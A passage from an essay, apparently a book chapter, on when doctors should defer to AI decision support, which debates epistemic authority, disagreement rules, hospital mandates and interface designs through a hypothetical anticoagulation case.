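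This gives Dr Parker a reason to doubt herself even though PE-TER's record is no better than hers. It is a bit like hearing that several colleagues would have given the full dose. But those colleagues never met this patient, and they may all have had a habit of treating every clot, however small, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

### Replacing the doctor's reasons or adding to them

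An epistemic authority is a source reliable enough on a subject that others have reason to put its judgement before their own. If PE-TER is one, Dr Parker still has to decide what to do with the reasons she already had. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two answers. Preemptionism holds that the system's output replaces her reasons, while the total evidence view treats the output as a weighty reason to consider along with her own.

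The main argument for replacement is about track records. If PE-TER is right more often than Dr Parker, she is more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one whenever she lets her own reasons change its answer. Giving her own view even a little weight would therefore make her less accurate.

This is a good argument when Dr Parker has no information that PE-TER lacks. Otherwise it can fail, because a track record is an average over many patients. PE-TER might be right 90 per cent of the time overall but much less often for patients whose last bleed nearly killed them, if it is recorded only as "previous bleed".

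The two views also have different consequences when the system errs. Suppose PE-TER has underestimated the effect of the kidney disease. If Dr Parker has put her own reasons aside, she has no grounds for suspecting this, and she can tell the patient only that the software recommended the drug. If she has kept them, her worry about the kidneys conflicts with the recommendation and gives her a reason to look again. Lange thinks replacement is riskier with AI than with human experts because software doesn't hesitate or sound unsure. Users may also assume that a system with a good record already accounts for whatever they know.

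Lange's own rule is that users should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question is outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

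The first two conditions give Dr Parker sensible things to check, such as whether PE-TER's validation included patients with small clots and earlier bleeds. The patient's account of the last bleed may satisfy the fourth. The third is awkward because Dr Parker is about as reliable as PE-TER. If she counts as the comparable person, she never has to defer to it; otherwise, she has to find somebody else who disagrees with it.

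The rule is also less like weighing than Lange suggests. Under it, the user either defers or doesn't, so it is closer to replacement with exceptions, and it doesn't cover what to do once an exception applies. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a more literal way of combining two opinions, which is to add the doctor's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescale the total. If Dr Parker thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the clot will grow and PE-TER's estimate is 6 per cent, the combined estimate is 4 per cent. This method works for probabilities, but not for the choice between giving a drug and withholding it, which has no midpoint.

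Lange thought few systems in 2025 would qualify for this kind of deference, because a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when an exception applied.

### Could medical AI be an authority at all?

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that no amount of accuracy would make today's medical AI an epistemic authority. They follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who thinks that doctors have authority because they have mastered a good method of inquiry, not because they hold a special stock of true beliefs. A doctor can help a patient understand what counts as a good reason for taking a drug. Doctors look for causes as well as correlations, while machine learning finds correlations in data. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that medical AI is a useful tool and should be subject to the authority of medical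 practice.

In the best-known reply, the ethicist Alex London points out that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. Much of medicine is like this. If proven reliability justifies using lithium, it should also justify using PE-TER. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine tries to close such gaps in knowledge, for instance with randomised trials. In their view, the fact that something works may be a practical reason to use it, but not a reason to treat it as an authority on what is true.

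This answer won't help Dr Parker much, since she has a practical decision to make. A better answer is that the evidence for lithium is already evidence about causes. In a randomised trial of lithium, chance determines who gets the drug, so if the patients who get it do better, lithium made them better, even if nobody knows how.

A system that learns from hospital records may have nothing comparable. Perhaps doctors gave the full dose to their sturdier patients and monitored the frail ones. The patients on the full dose would then have done better whatever the drug did, and PE-TER could learn to recommend it to someone too frail to take it. This is a good reason to be wary of PE-TER's advice about treatment, but a much weaker reason to doubt its finding that there is a clot, which doesn't depend on what any treatment does.

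A trial could address the concern about causes. If researchers randomly assigned patients to care guided by PE-TER or to ordinary care, and the PE-TER group did better, they would have shown that following PE-TER improves outcomes, even if no one could explain its advice. The concern is about how people have tested a system, and it doesn't show that an AI can never be an authority.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, accepts that AI will displace doctors' epistemic authority if it comes to outperform them, but thinks patients would lose out because they could rely on the AI but not trust it. Trust involves expecting goodwill, whereas a burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave at nine every morning without trusting the homeowner. The patient with the clot can trust Dr Parker to take their fear of another bleed seriously. That is a reason for a doctor to stay involved, but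 it doesn't make her estimate of the risk better than PE-TER's.

### Explanation or validation

Before relying on PE-TER, Dr Parker may want to know why it recommended the full dose. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out two positions on whether she needs to. On the Validation View, she may use the output if the system has passed the kind of testing that drugs and medical devices go through. On the Explanation View, she also needs an explanation of this particular output.

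Critics of the Explanation View say that the available explanations are poor. A heat map shows which part of a scan mattered but not what the system detected there, so doctors tend to assume that the system detected whatever they noticed themselves. An explanation may also not match how the system reached its answer. Holm replies that science is full of useful simplifications. The ideal gas law isn't strictly true of any real gas, but it explains how gases behave. This reply is fair in principle, but physicists have tested the gas law and know where it breaks down, and Holm admits that explanations of AI have yet to meet that standard.

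Holm's main argument for explanation is that doctors are supposed to make many decisions together with the patient. Bjerring and Busch give the example of Mary, who has breast cancer and strongly prefers one treatment. An opaque system ranks that treatment far below removing both breasts. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't tell her why the one she wants has such a poor chance of success. Bjerring and Busch think this is a real conflict between following the best evidence and involving the patient, and they don't claim to resolve it.

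They also consider the objection that ordinary drugs and tests are opaque too. When a doctor doesn't understand a blood test, some expert usually does. When nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can at least check whether the patient resembles the people in the trials. The doctor may not be able to check even that for a system that combines thousands of facts about a patient.

Dr Parker's patient will probably ask why they should take an anticoagulant again when they bled last time. They need to know whether the recommendation took that bleed into account, how likely another one is, and what the drug would prevent. They wouldn't learn this from hearing that PE-TER has passed its tests, or even from a perfect account of how it processed the scan. A system could report all this without anyone understanding its inner workings.

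Holm accepts that validating the AI may be enough, without an explanation, where the patient has no real choice to make.

### Freedom to overrule and the burden of proof

Many doctors would say that Dr Parker must be free to overrule PE-TER, since she is the one who answers to the patient. She can't honestly defend a recommendation she can't check. International guidelines on medical AI generally require that a person be able to reject the output. In a survey reported in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 per cent of the students thought that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4 per cent favoured the algorithm.

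Professionals who are free to overrule a system still need to know when to do it. Pozzi and colleagues complain that, under the guidelines, people should overrule AI "when necessary" but have to work out for themselves when that is. They cite the 2015 Smiler rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

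Not being able to check PE-TER's reasoning is a reason for Dr Parker to be less confident in the full dose, but it isn't evidence that monitoring is safer. She can't fully inspect her own clinical intuition either. She would have a reason to overrule PE-TER if she learned that the patient bled badly on a much smaller dose last year, but not if she just found the software hard to understand.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel worry that doctors will have to do all the justifying. Once PE-TER has recommended the full dose, Dr Parker has to defend her disagreement, although PE-TER can't take responsibility if its recommendation is wrong. The malpractice experiments suggest that a fatal clot after rejecting the advice would also be harder to defend than a fatal bleed after following it.

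Doctors could respond by no longer suggesting rare diagnoses, which are more likely to be wrong. They could also wait for the system's answer and agree with it, so that no disagreement appears. The system would then replace their expertise even though they still officially made every decision.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel think doctors should still bear some of the burden. If Dr Parker can see how someone might reasonably reach PE-TER's recommendation, she needs a reason to reject it, just as she would if it came from a colleague. She has this duty because she is morally responsible for the patient, not because PE-TER is a superior authority. She therefore keeps the final decision and what they call the "prerogative to be wrong".

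This is mostly right, but the better PE-TER's record is, the stronger her reason needs to be.

### Asking another doctor

When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons until one of them changes their mind or both see that they need more evidence. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a doctor can't do this with an AI system. Dr Parker could adjust the settings of the AI system PE-TER until it produced an answer she liked, but then it would no longer be a check on her judgement. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor must give an opinion if the AI diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's, but nothing more is required if the two diagnoses agree.

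Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy in which a doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague sends back a different diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the first doctor shouldn't adopt the colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

The analogy shows that the surviving doctor has to take responsibility for the decision, but the colleague's death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be right. If the colleague was the country's leading expert on lung clots, ignoring the note would be reckless. The argument is also weaker for language models because they can answer objections, though they still can't share responsibility.

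Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnoses rather than treatments, and Pozzi and colleagues have two objections to using it for the patient with the clot. The first is that a lung clot needs prompt treatment, and finding another doctor takes time. This isn't very convincing here, because the patient is stable and Dr Parker already plans to wait and watch, so she probably has time to phone a specialist. The second objection is more convincing. The specialist might recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and the rule doesn't cover what Dr Parker should do with three conflicting opinions.

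The rule is also questionable when doctor and system agree. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that the burden of justification should be the same whether a doctor and a system agree or disagree, because they can agree and both be wrong. If PE-TER had also recommended monitoring, the rule would have required nothing more. Yet both recommendations might have depended on an old note about a bleeding ulcer that had healed years ago. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that demanding a justification only for disagreement is unwarranted unless someone already knows whether the doctor or the system is right.

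Suppose a doctor gets a yes-or-no decision right 80 per cent of the time and a system gets it right 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 71 cases out of 100 and both be wrong in only three of those. They will disagree in the other 29, and the doctor will be wrong in 17 of those. It therefore makes sense to send the disagreements to a second doctor first.

The argument depends on the doctor's and the system's errors being unrelated, which they often aren't. The system may have learned from doctors who make the same mistakes, or the doctor may have seen the system's answer before deciding. If both are wrong in ten cases out of 100 instead of three, almost 12 per cent of their agreements will be wrong, and half of the doctor's 20 errors will never reach a second doctor. A hospital that adopted the rule would still need to check some of the agreements.

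### Finding the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues recommend asking what a disagreement is about before deciding how to respond. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence. She has seen how the patient looks and heard about the last bleed, while PE-TER can compare the scan with thousands of others. In that case she could look for more evidence, repeat a test, or suspend judgement.

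They may instead have the same evidence but weigh it differently. For example, both may take the bleed into account but disagree about how much it raises the risk of another. Or they may differ about values. PE-TER's advice is cautious about the clot and Dr Parker's is cautious about bleeding, so telling her to be careful won't resolve the disagreement.

If the disagreement is about values, the patient should have a large say. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns against asking patients to choose between a doctor and an AI when they can't assess either, and leaves the clinician responsible for protecting patients' interests. But Dr Parker can consult the patient without asking whether she or the software is more reliable. She can explain that there is a clot, that she and the software recommend different things, and what each option risks. The patient can then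 say which outcome they fear more.

Pozzi and colleagues also suggest a compromise between deferring to PE-TER and overruling it. PE-TER's recommendation might lead Dr Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of anticoagulant, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment.

This may be good medicine, but not because it lies between the two recommendations. The table adds two possible results for the short course to the invented numbers from earlier.

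| Outcomes per 1,000 patients | Serious clots | Major bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 30 | 10 |
| Full dose | 10 | 50 |
| Short course, if its results are exactly halfway | 20 | 30 |
| Short course, if its results are better than halfway | 15 | 20 |

If the results are exactly halfway, the short course is never better than both alternatives. The full dose is better if a clot is more than twice as bad as a bleed, and monitoring is better if it is less. With the results in the bottom row, the short course is best if a clot is between two-thirds and six times as bad as a bleed. Dr Parker needs evidence about short courses to know which row is closer to the truth.

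Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for disagreements, because the causes of disagreement vary too much and both sides can be wrong. They are right that a single rule would handle some cases badly. But their approach requires Dr Parker to work out why PE-TER disagrees with her, and they accept that this gets harder as systems draw on more kinds of evidence. A hospital would also find it difficult to tell whether a doctor had thought carefully about a recommendation or had merely written that she had.

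Pozzi and colleagues leave the detailed criteria to future research, including what to do when the disagreement persists. Dr Parker might check the records, talk to the patient, phone a specialist, and still think that the risk of bleeding is twice as high as PE-TER's estimate. Pozzi and colleagues don't want to treat either side as the authority, but she has to act on one of the two estimates or something in between. If she has no relevant information that PE-TER lacks, her best remaining guide is how often each of them has been right about similar patients.

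## When an institution may force a professional to follow the system

If PE-TER has a much better record than Dr Parker on patients like this one, and she knows nothing relevant that it hasn't taken into account, she ought to defer to it. It doesn't follow that the hospital may force her to. Similarly, a patient with high blood pressure ought to take the prescribed tablets, but nobody may force them to.

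A hospital may have good grounds for requiring its doctors to follow the software, even if this gives the wrong answer in some cases. It writes one rule for all of them and can't tell in advance who will be right to disagree, or when. A speed limit likewise applies to excellent drivers on empty roads.

### The overconfidence argument

The main argument for compulsion comes from Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book. People make predictable mistakes in reasoning and overestimate how well they reason, so they can see why others should rely on corrective tools but not why they should do so themselves. If that is right, somebody else has to impose a tool for it to help much, because those who need it most will think they can do without it.

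Cassam (2017), in *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge*, collects evidence that doctors fit this description. People in general are right about 80 per cent of the time when they say they are certain of an answer, and about 70 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure. Meyer and colleagues found that physicians were much less accurate on difficult cases but only slightly less confident, so they may not ask for further tests in the cases that most need them. Other researchers blame overconfidence for doctors' habit of ignoring decision support.

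Telling doctors about the problem may not solve it. Cassam calls overconfidence a "stealthy" vice because it makes itself hard to detect. An overconfident doctor is unlikely to look for overconfidence, whereas a careless doctor can be humble enough to admit to carelessness. Even clear feedback can fail to reduce overconfidence. Evaluators in the Israeli army watched candidates for officer training and predicted how well they would do. They later learned that their predictions were little better than guesses, but they felt just as sure about the next candidate.

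Cassam therefore favours forcing functions, which are design features that prevent a mistake whatever the person believes. One example is a car that won't lock while the key is in the ignition. An outside body can impose a forcing function, such as a hard stop in prescribing software.

This is a reasonable argument, but a hospital can't conclude that its doctors are overconfident just because they ignore its software. The nurse at UC Davis who doubted a sepsis alert, for example, had a good reason. Doctors can also be underconfident, and those who accept wrong advice too easily need the opposite of a mandate. The hospital has to find out how often its doctors are right when they overrule the system.

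Some of Cassam's evidence also points to a gentler remedy. When researchers ask people how many of their answers were right, instead of how sure they are of each one, their estimates are nearly accurate. So a doctor may accept that a quarter of their confident diagnoses are wrong while feeling certain about the patient in front of them. Such a doctor could sensibly agree in advance to a rule that will annoy them later, so the hospital should ask for doctors' agreement before compelling them to follow it.

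Marwaha, Choi and colleagues agree in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that accurate recommendations aren't enough, because the software also has to change doctors' minds when the doctors are wrong. But they suggest structured ways for doctors and algorithms to interact, which might achieve this without a mandate.

Overconfidence affects hospital managers too. Joshi cites Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, in which the better forecasters were more tentative. The people most eager to correct others may therefore be poorly qualified to do so. Managers need evidence to justify their confidence in the software.

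### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) acknowledges in *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism* that showing epistemic paternalism isn't always wrong doesn't establish when it is right. He proposes two conditions that he thinks are together enough to justify a large-scale policy.

The *burden-of-proof condition* requires whoever interferes to show, from the available evidence, that it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit", compared with the relevant alternatives. "Benefit" here means an epistemic benefit, such as more accurate beliefs.

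The *alignment condition* requires that all other relevant reasons, such as privacy or fairness, either support the interference or have no bearing on it. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that controls every school and news outlet and removes all misleading information. Citizens might end up with much more accurate beliefs, but there would still be strong reasons not to let a government do this. Under this condition, policymakers need to know only whether each reason supports the interference, opposes it, or has no bearing on it, and don't have to decide how many true beliefs are worth a given loss of freedom.

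Taken literally, "everyone" sets a very high standard. In the bail study, an estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software, so requiring all 62 to follow it would have made about six of them less accurate. But the court couldn't reliably identify those six, so it could say only that the rule would probably help any particular judge. Requiring that a rule probably help each person is more practical, because hardly any rule helps everyone it binds.

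In medicine, the hospital must also consider whether patients benefit, and a rule that helps patients on average can still harm a particular group. A cardiac score might help most people but regularly be wrong for those with kidney disease. The hospital should check for such groups before it makes the score compulsory.

A hospital that wants to make doctors follow diagnostic software has to compare that mandate with the best arrangement short of a mandate. Even if the software diagnoses better than doctors do, doctors who must follow it might not do better than doctors who can consult it and then decide for themselves.

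To meet the burden of proof, a hospital that requires doctors to follow a model needs evidence that patients do better under that rule, not just that the model predicts accurately. Suppose a model predicts which patients will die even with intensive care, and the hospital requires doctors to withhold intensive care from the patients it marks as hopeless. Most of those patients will then die, including some whom treatment would have saved, and their deaths will make the model look more accurate than before.

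### When the reasons conflict

An obvious weakness of the alignment condition is that a trivial reason against interfering can block a very good policy. Bullock gives the example of Daphne, who has had a genetic test because her children might inherit Tay-Sachs disease. She becomes pregnant and decides she no longer wants the result. Her doctor knows the test was clear and can see her growing more anxious. Telling her would go against her wishes, so the condition forbids it, but Bullock thinks the relief would probably outweigh the intrusion.

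Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, describes a similar case in which a bone-marrow donor with hypochondriac tendencies asks not to hear about side effects, and the doctor decides to say that the operation went well. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that such exceptions exist but thinks they are unusual.

Bullock disagrees, arguing that competent adults have "personal sovereignty", a right to make the decisions that mainly affect themselves, and that any interference with someone's inquiry for their own good infringes this right. If so, there is always a reason against interfering, and the alignment condition would never permit it. Bullock concludes that we have to weigh the reasons for and against interfering after all.

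The objection from personal sovereignty is weaker for professionals. The decision whether to discharge a 68-year-old with chest pain mainly affects the patient, so the doctor's sovereignty doesn't cover it. Still, a compulsory score nearly always has some drawback, even if it only takes up two minutes of a consultation. Alignment is a useful first check, since a rule with good evidence and no drawbacks is easy to defend. But most rules will fail the check, and the hospital will have to weigh their drawbacks against their benefits.

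### Expertise doesn't give anyone permission

Goldman thought that this kind of interference is justified only if we have reason to think the person interfering is an expert. Croce argues that expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary. An absent-minded professor who gives away the answer to a mathematical problem does the student a disservice, despite being a great expert.

To show that expertise isn't necessary, Croce describes two experienced recruiters, Emma and Frank, who are filling 20 jobs. Emma notices that Frank has become biased against women, so she gives him 200 anonymised CVs and asks him to choose the best 40. She knows no more about recruitment than he does, but she is justified because she can see his bias and knows how to get round it.

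A person who interferes must be better placed to judge the point at issue than the person they interfere with, even if only because they lack a bias, and must understand what would help. Croce extends this to institutions, whose procedures can reflect the good judgement of the people who design them. The statisticians who introduce a prediction model in a hospital should understand what the clinicians there need.

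Before a hospital makes a cardiac score compulsory in its emergency department, somebody has to watch the department at work. The software company may know exactly how its score performed in testing but not know that nurses there record the pulse an hour before a doctor sees the patient. A leading cardiologist on the hospital's committee may not know this either.

Croce also requires the person who interferes to reach the right decision through competence, not luck. This is a fair test of a manager, but it matters less for judging a rule. If a careless manager makes staff follow a score and a good trial later shows that the score saves lives, the hospital should keep using it, even if the manager should perhaps be replaced.

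Croce's last version of the recruitment case is less convincing. Frank distrusts his colleagues, and Emma knows that hiding the applicants' identities will damage his trust in her. Croce concludes that she shouldn't hide them. But this leaves out the women applying for the jobs, whose fair treatment seems more important than Frank's feelings about Emma. Similarly, a hospital should care if a mandate insults its doctors, but it shouldn't let patients die to avoid insulting them.

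### Bullock's dilemma when the patient benefits

Bullock asks a more basic question, which is why improving people's beliefs would justify interfering at all. If the answer is that better beliefs make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism that works through beliefs, and we should be equally willing to make people's beliefs worse whenever that helps them. For example, a placebo may relieve pain by deceiving the patient, and exaggerated warnings about drugs may keep some people from trying them.

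The other answer is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Bullock imagines someone playing you physics lectures while you sleep. You learn quantum mechanics, but it doesn't interest you or improve your wellbeing, and the intrusion still seems wrong. Bullock therefore argues that epistemic paternalism is either not a distinct kind of paternalism or very hard to justify.

Bullock aims this at interference with competent people for their own benefit, whereas a compulsory cardiac score mainly benefits patients. The hospital can therefore defend the score as protection for other people, like a drink-driving law, without claiming that a doctor's knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Croce similarly says in a note that even if a colleague may not interfere with the biased recruiter for the recruiter's own good, it may be legitimate to do so to protect the applicants' right to a fair assessment.

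A hospital that forces doctors to follow software because the results are better needs a separate commitment not to mislead them. Suppose the software calculates an 80 per cent chance that a patient is having a heart attack, and the hospital has it display 95 per cent because doctors take more notice of higher numbers. If patients' health is the only thing that counts, this is acceptable as long as it works. But a doctor might pass the false figure on to a patient who is deciding whether to stay, and doctors who discovered the trick would discount every later warning.

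Croce replies to Bullock that autonomy includes good judgement and comes in degrees, so some interference can increase it. In his example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believed conspiracy theories about the CIA, and she has asked a friend not to discuss the subject. The friend invites her to dinner and shows her the evidence against the theories. Croce thinks this is justified even if it makes Sarah's life worse, because she can now think for herself. Bernal and Axtell report that Ahlstrom-Vij gives a similar reply, saying such measures are meant to help people form informed beliefs.

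These replies support making doctors *look* at a score, or at a record of the heart attacks they have missed, which gives them more evidence and leaves them free to judge it. The replies do not support making doctors *follow* the score, which overrides their judgement without changing it and can be justified only by the benefit to patients.

### What professional autonomy protects

Many doctors would reply that deciding what is medically right is their job. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) distinguishes two things a doctor might mean by this. Personal autonomy protects a doctor's conscience, for example when they refuse to perform an abortion. Professional autonomy is the freedom to judge what a patient needs and recommend it.

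A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none. Funer and Wiesing say that doctors have no comparable right to be arbitrary, because they have professional autonomy only so that they can serve patients. If limiting that autonomy would serve patients better, an institution may limit it, and perhaps has to.

They still conclude that doctors need this freedom for now. General rules can't cover every patient's circumstances, and a system can't account for facts or groups of people missing from its data. Their principle seems right, but the conclusion depends on the quality of the software, which has improved a great deal since 2024. Doctors who defend their autonomy in this way have to accept that they may lose it for one task after another as the evidence changes.

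Even then, there is a reason to let doctors refuse. Under the International Code of Medical Ethics, physicians must not alter their sound judgement on instructions that conflict with medical considerations. A doctor who can refuse protects patients from an employer that presents cost-cutting as accuracy. A trial won't measure this benefit, because it tests the rule as designed, and managers may later adjust the rule to save money. Institutions should therefore allow exceptions even to a very good tool, and shouldn't let the people trying to cut costs set its thresholds.

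### Understanding and patients' values

Under a mandate, doctors may also lose some of the understanding that Pritchard counts as an epistemic good. No patient would accept a higher risk of dying just to deepen their doctor's understanding of cardiology, but doctors need that understanding to treat patients whom the score doesn't cover and to notice when the score is wrong. The hospital should check for any loss of understanding and count it as a risk to future patients.

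Ahlstrom-Vij might be less worried. In *Esoteric Reliabilism* (2019), he suggests that most people should treat certain rules of thumb as basic standards of good reasoning, while a few know that the rules matter only because they lead to true beliefs. In a hospital, those few would presumably be the statisticians. But a doctor or nurse will often be the first to see that a rule has stopped working, so they also need to know what it is for.

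A mandate can also impose the hospital's values on patients. Funer and Wiesing warn that applying an AI recommendation against a patient's preferences is itself paternalism. The hospital may require Dr Parker to accept PE-TER's estimate of the risk of bleeding, but the patient must remain free to decide what to do about that risk.

### Who is responsible when the doctor had no choice?

If the hospital makes Dr Parker give the full dose and the patient bleeds to death, it would be unfair to blame her for the decision. Her lack of voluntary control can't fully explain why, because, as Cassam points out, we blame people for arrogance and contempt, which they don't choose either. Cassam adopts the view that people are answerable for whatever reflects their own judgement, because we can reasonably ask them to justify it.

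This gives a sensible way to divide responsibility between doctor and hospital. An overconfident doctor who rejects good advice is answerable for doing so, even if the overconfidence is involuntary. A doctor who obeys a mandate isn't answerable for the diagnosis, because it doesn't reflect the doctor's judgement. The hospital should have to justify that diagnosis. The doctor is still responsible for entering the data honestly, reporting facts that the system lacks and telling the patient about the risks.

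A hospital that requires doctors to follow a system can't fairly leave them to take the blame for the system's mistakes. The hospital's willingness to accept the blame is also a useful test of how strong it thinks the evidence for the system is.

### Effects outside the paternalist's expertise

Joshi argues that epistemic paternalism is harder to do well than it looks, because a piece of evidence can bear on more than one question. In his example, Mustard wants Peacock to realise that Wadsworth committed a murder, so he hides the fact that someone saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening, because he thinks Peacock would make too much of it. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But the sighting, combined with what Peacock already knew about Scarlett's job and gambling debts, would have shown that Scarlett was in on Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Joshi calls such side effects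 "epistemic spillovers".

To avoid them, the paternalist would need knowledge of the person's other evidence and expertise in every field the hidden fact might affect. Few people have either. Joshi thinks courts are an exception because the verdict matters far more than anything else a juror might get wrong, and because jurors can look into whatever they like after the trial.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose its cardiologists hide slightly raised troponin results from emergency doctors because those doctors admit too many patients because of them. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and its level can also rise when a clot in the lung strains the heart. A doctor who had noticed the patient's swollen leg might have suspected a clot if they had also seen the troponin result. A rule that makes doctors follow a score can have a similar effect without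 hiding anything, if it stops them from acting on other facts.

Joshi's argument raises the standard of proof, but a hospital can meet it in a way that Mustard can't. Without knowing what every doctor knows, it can compare all deaths and all serious missed diagnoses, including those unrelated to the heart, under different rules. A trial that counted only heart attacks would miss the spillovers.

### Two compulsory scores

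Suppose a group of ten hospitals has a score that estimates the risk of a heart attack in patients with chest pain. The group randomly assigns each period in its emergency departments to one of three rules, and treats 50,000 patients under each rule. Deaths from other causes and other missed diagnoses are about the same under all three. The numbers are invented.

| Per 10,000 patients | Missed heart attacks | Unnecessary admissions |
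|---|---|---|
| Doctors may look at the score | 60 | 600 |
| Doctors must look at the score | 40 | 620 |
| Doctors must follow the score unless a senior doctor agrees otherwise | 30 | 700 |

Making doctors look at the score is easy to justify. It prevents 20 missed heart attacks at the cost of 20 unnecessary admissions.

The relevant alternative to making clinicians follow the score is the policy in the middle row. Compared with that policy, the strictest rule prevents ten more missed heart attacks and causes 80 more unnecessary admissions, so it is worthwhile only if missing a heart attack is more than eight times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The strictest rule looks better when compared with the optional score, because it prevents 30 more missed heart attacks and causes 100 more unnecessary admissions.

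If we keep the earlier assumption that it is 20 times as bad, the group may make its doctors follow the score. The burden of proof is met, provided the score doesn't do worse for some group of patients. The alignment condition isn't strictly met, because the 80 unnecessary nights in hospital are a reason against the rule, but the reasons for it are stronger. Patients must remain free to go home, and the hospitals must accept responsibility for the rule's mistakes.

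This verdict would change if the doctors were right more often. Under the middle rule, they sent home 90 patients whom the strictest rule would have admitted, and were right about 80 of them, or 89 per cent. On the same assumption, they would have to be right about 95 per cent of the time. The group can keep checking this, because it will usually become clear whether a patient kept in hospital against the doctor's advice had a heart attack. If more than 95 per cent of the doctors' requests to send patients home start to prove right, the group should go back to requiring them only to look. It should also reconsider if the diagnosis of other conditions gets worse or the developer changes the model.

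Now suppose a hospital in another region buys the same score and makes its doctors follow it from the first day. Its patients are older, more of them have kidney disease, and its laboratory uses a different blood test. However good the original trial was, the hospital hasn't met the burden of proof, because nobody knows whether the results apply there. Hospitals took the same kind of risk with the Epic Sepsis Model.

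The hospital can't claim that its reasons are aligned either. It may know of no reason against the rule, but that is because it hasn't looked for one. False alarms, for example, could fill beds that other patients need.

A hospital could first run an AI risk score for several months without showing it to anyone, and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. If the predictions were accurate, the hospital could show the score to doctors, and then test whether making them follow it helped. It might need less local evidence if the score's original trial had included hospitals like this one and found similar results at all of them.

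Whether a hospital may require doctors to follow a score also depends on the alternative. If the only doctor on duty at night is a trainee with nobody to phone, an imperfectly tested score may be better than the trainee's unaided judgement, and the hospital could reasonably require the trainee to follow it until a senior doctor arrives. That requirement would no longer be justified if the silent test showed that, in patients with kidney disease, the score missed heart attacks that the trainees were catching.

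## Designs that keep the professional reasoning

Even when doctors are free to reject the software's advice, a hospital still has to decide when and in what form they see it, and what they must do before acting on it. Researchers have tried six main designs.

| Design | What the doctor does | Failure it targets | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit first | Records a diagnosis, then sees the advice and keeps or changes the diagnosis | Anchoring on the advice | Up to a minute or two per case |
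| Required reasons | Types a reason for accepting or rejecting the advice | Accepting or dismissing it out of habit | A sentence per decision |
| Critique | Writes a plan, then reads objections to it | Settling on a diagnosis too early | Reading, and sometimes revising |
| Displayed uncertainty | Reads a confidence signal beside the advice | Trusting all advice equally | Seconds, plus extra checking when confidence is low |
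| Selective warnings | Works as usual until the software detects a probable error | Oversights and alert fatigue | Little, except in cases with a warning |
| Routing | Decides only the cases the software doesn't handle | Combining good advice badly | Saves time |

### Committing before seeing the advice

Under the first design, the doctor treating the 68-year-old takes the history, examines the patient and records "probable stomach problem, outpatient follow-up". The software shows its estimate, a high probability of a cardiac event, only after the doctor has recorded this. The doctor then either changes the plan or keeps it. The hospital also gets a record of the doctor's unaided judgement.

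This is an example of cognitive forcing, interrupting a quick or habitual response so that the person has to think. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry used the term in 2003 for mental habits that doctors could teach themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built the idea into software and asked 199 people to make decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to get it. Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

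A later experiment with professionals was less encouraging. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first seems to have made them stick to their own answers rather than helped them judge the advice better.

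Some developers are instead building tools that give advice before the professional has formed a view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study of a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient. Advice at that stage can prompt a question the doctor would have forgotten, but the doctor then has no independent view to compare it with. The researchers reported a sign of over-reliance.

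### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Seventy American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

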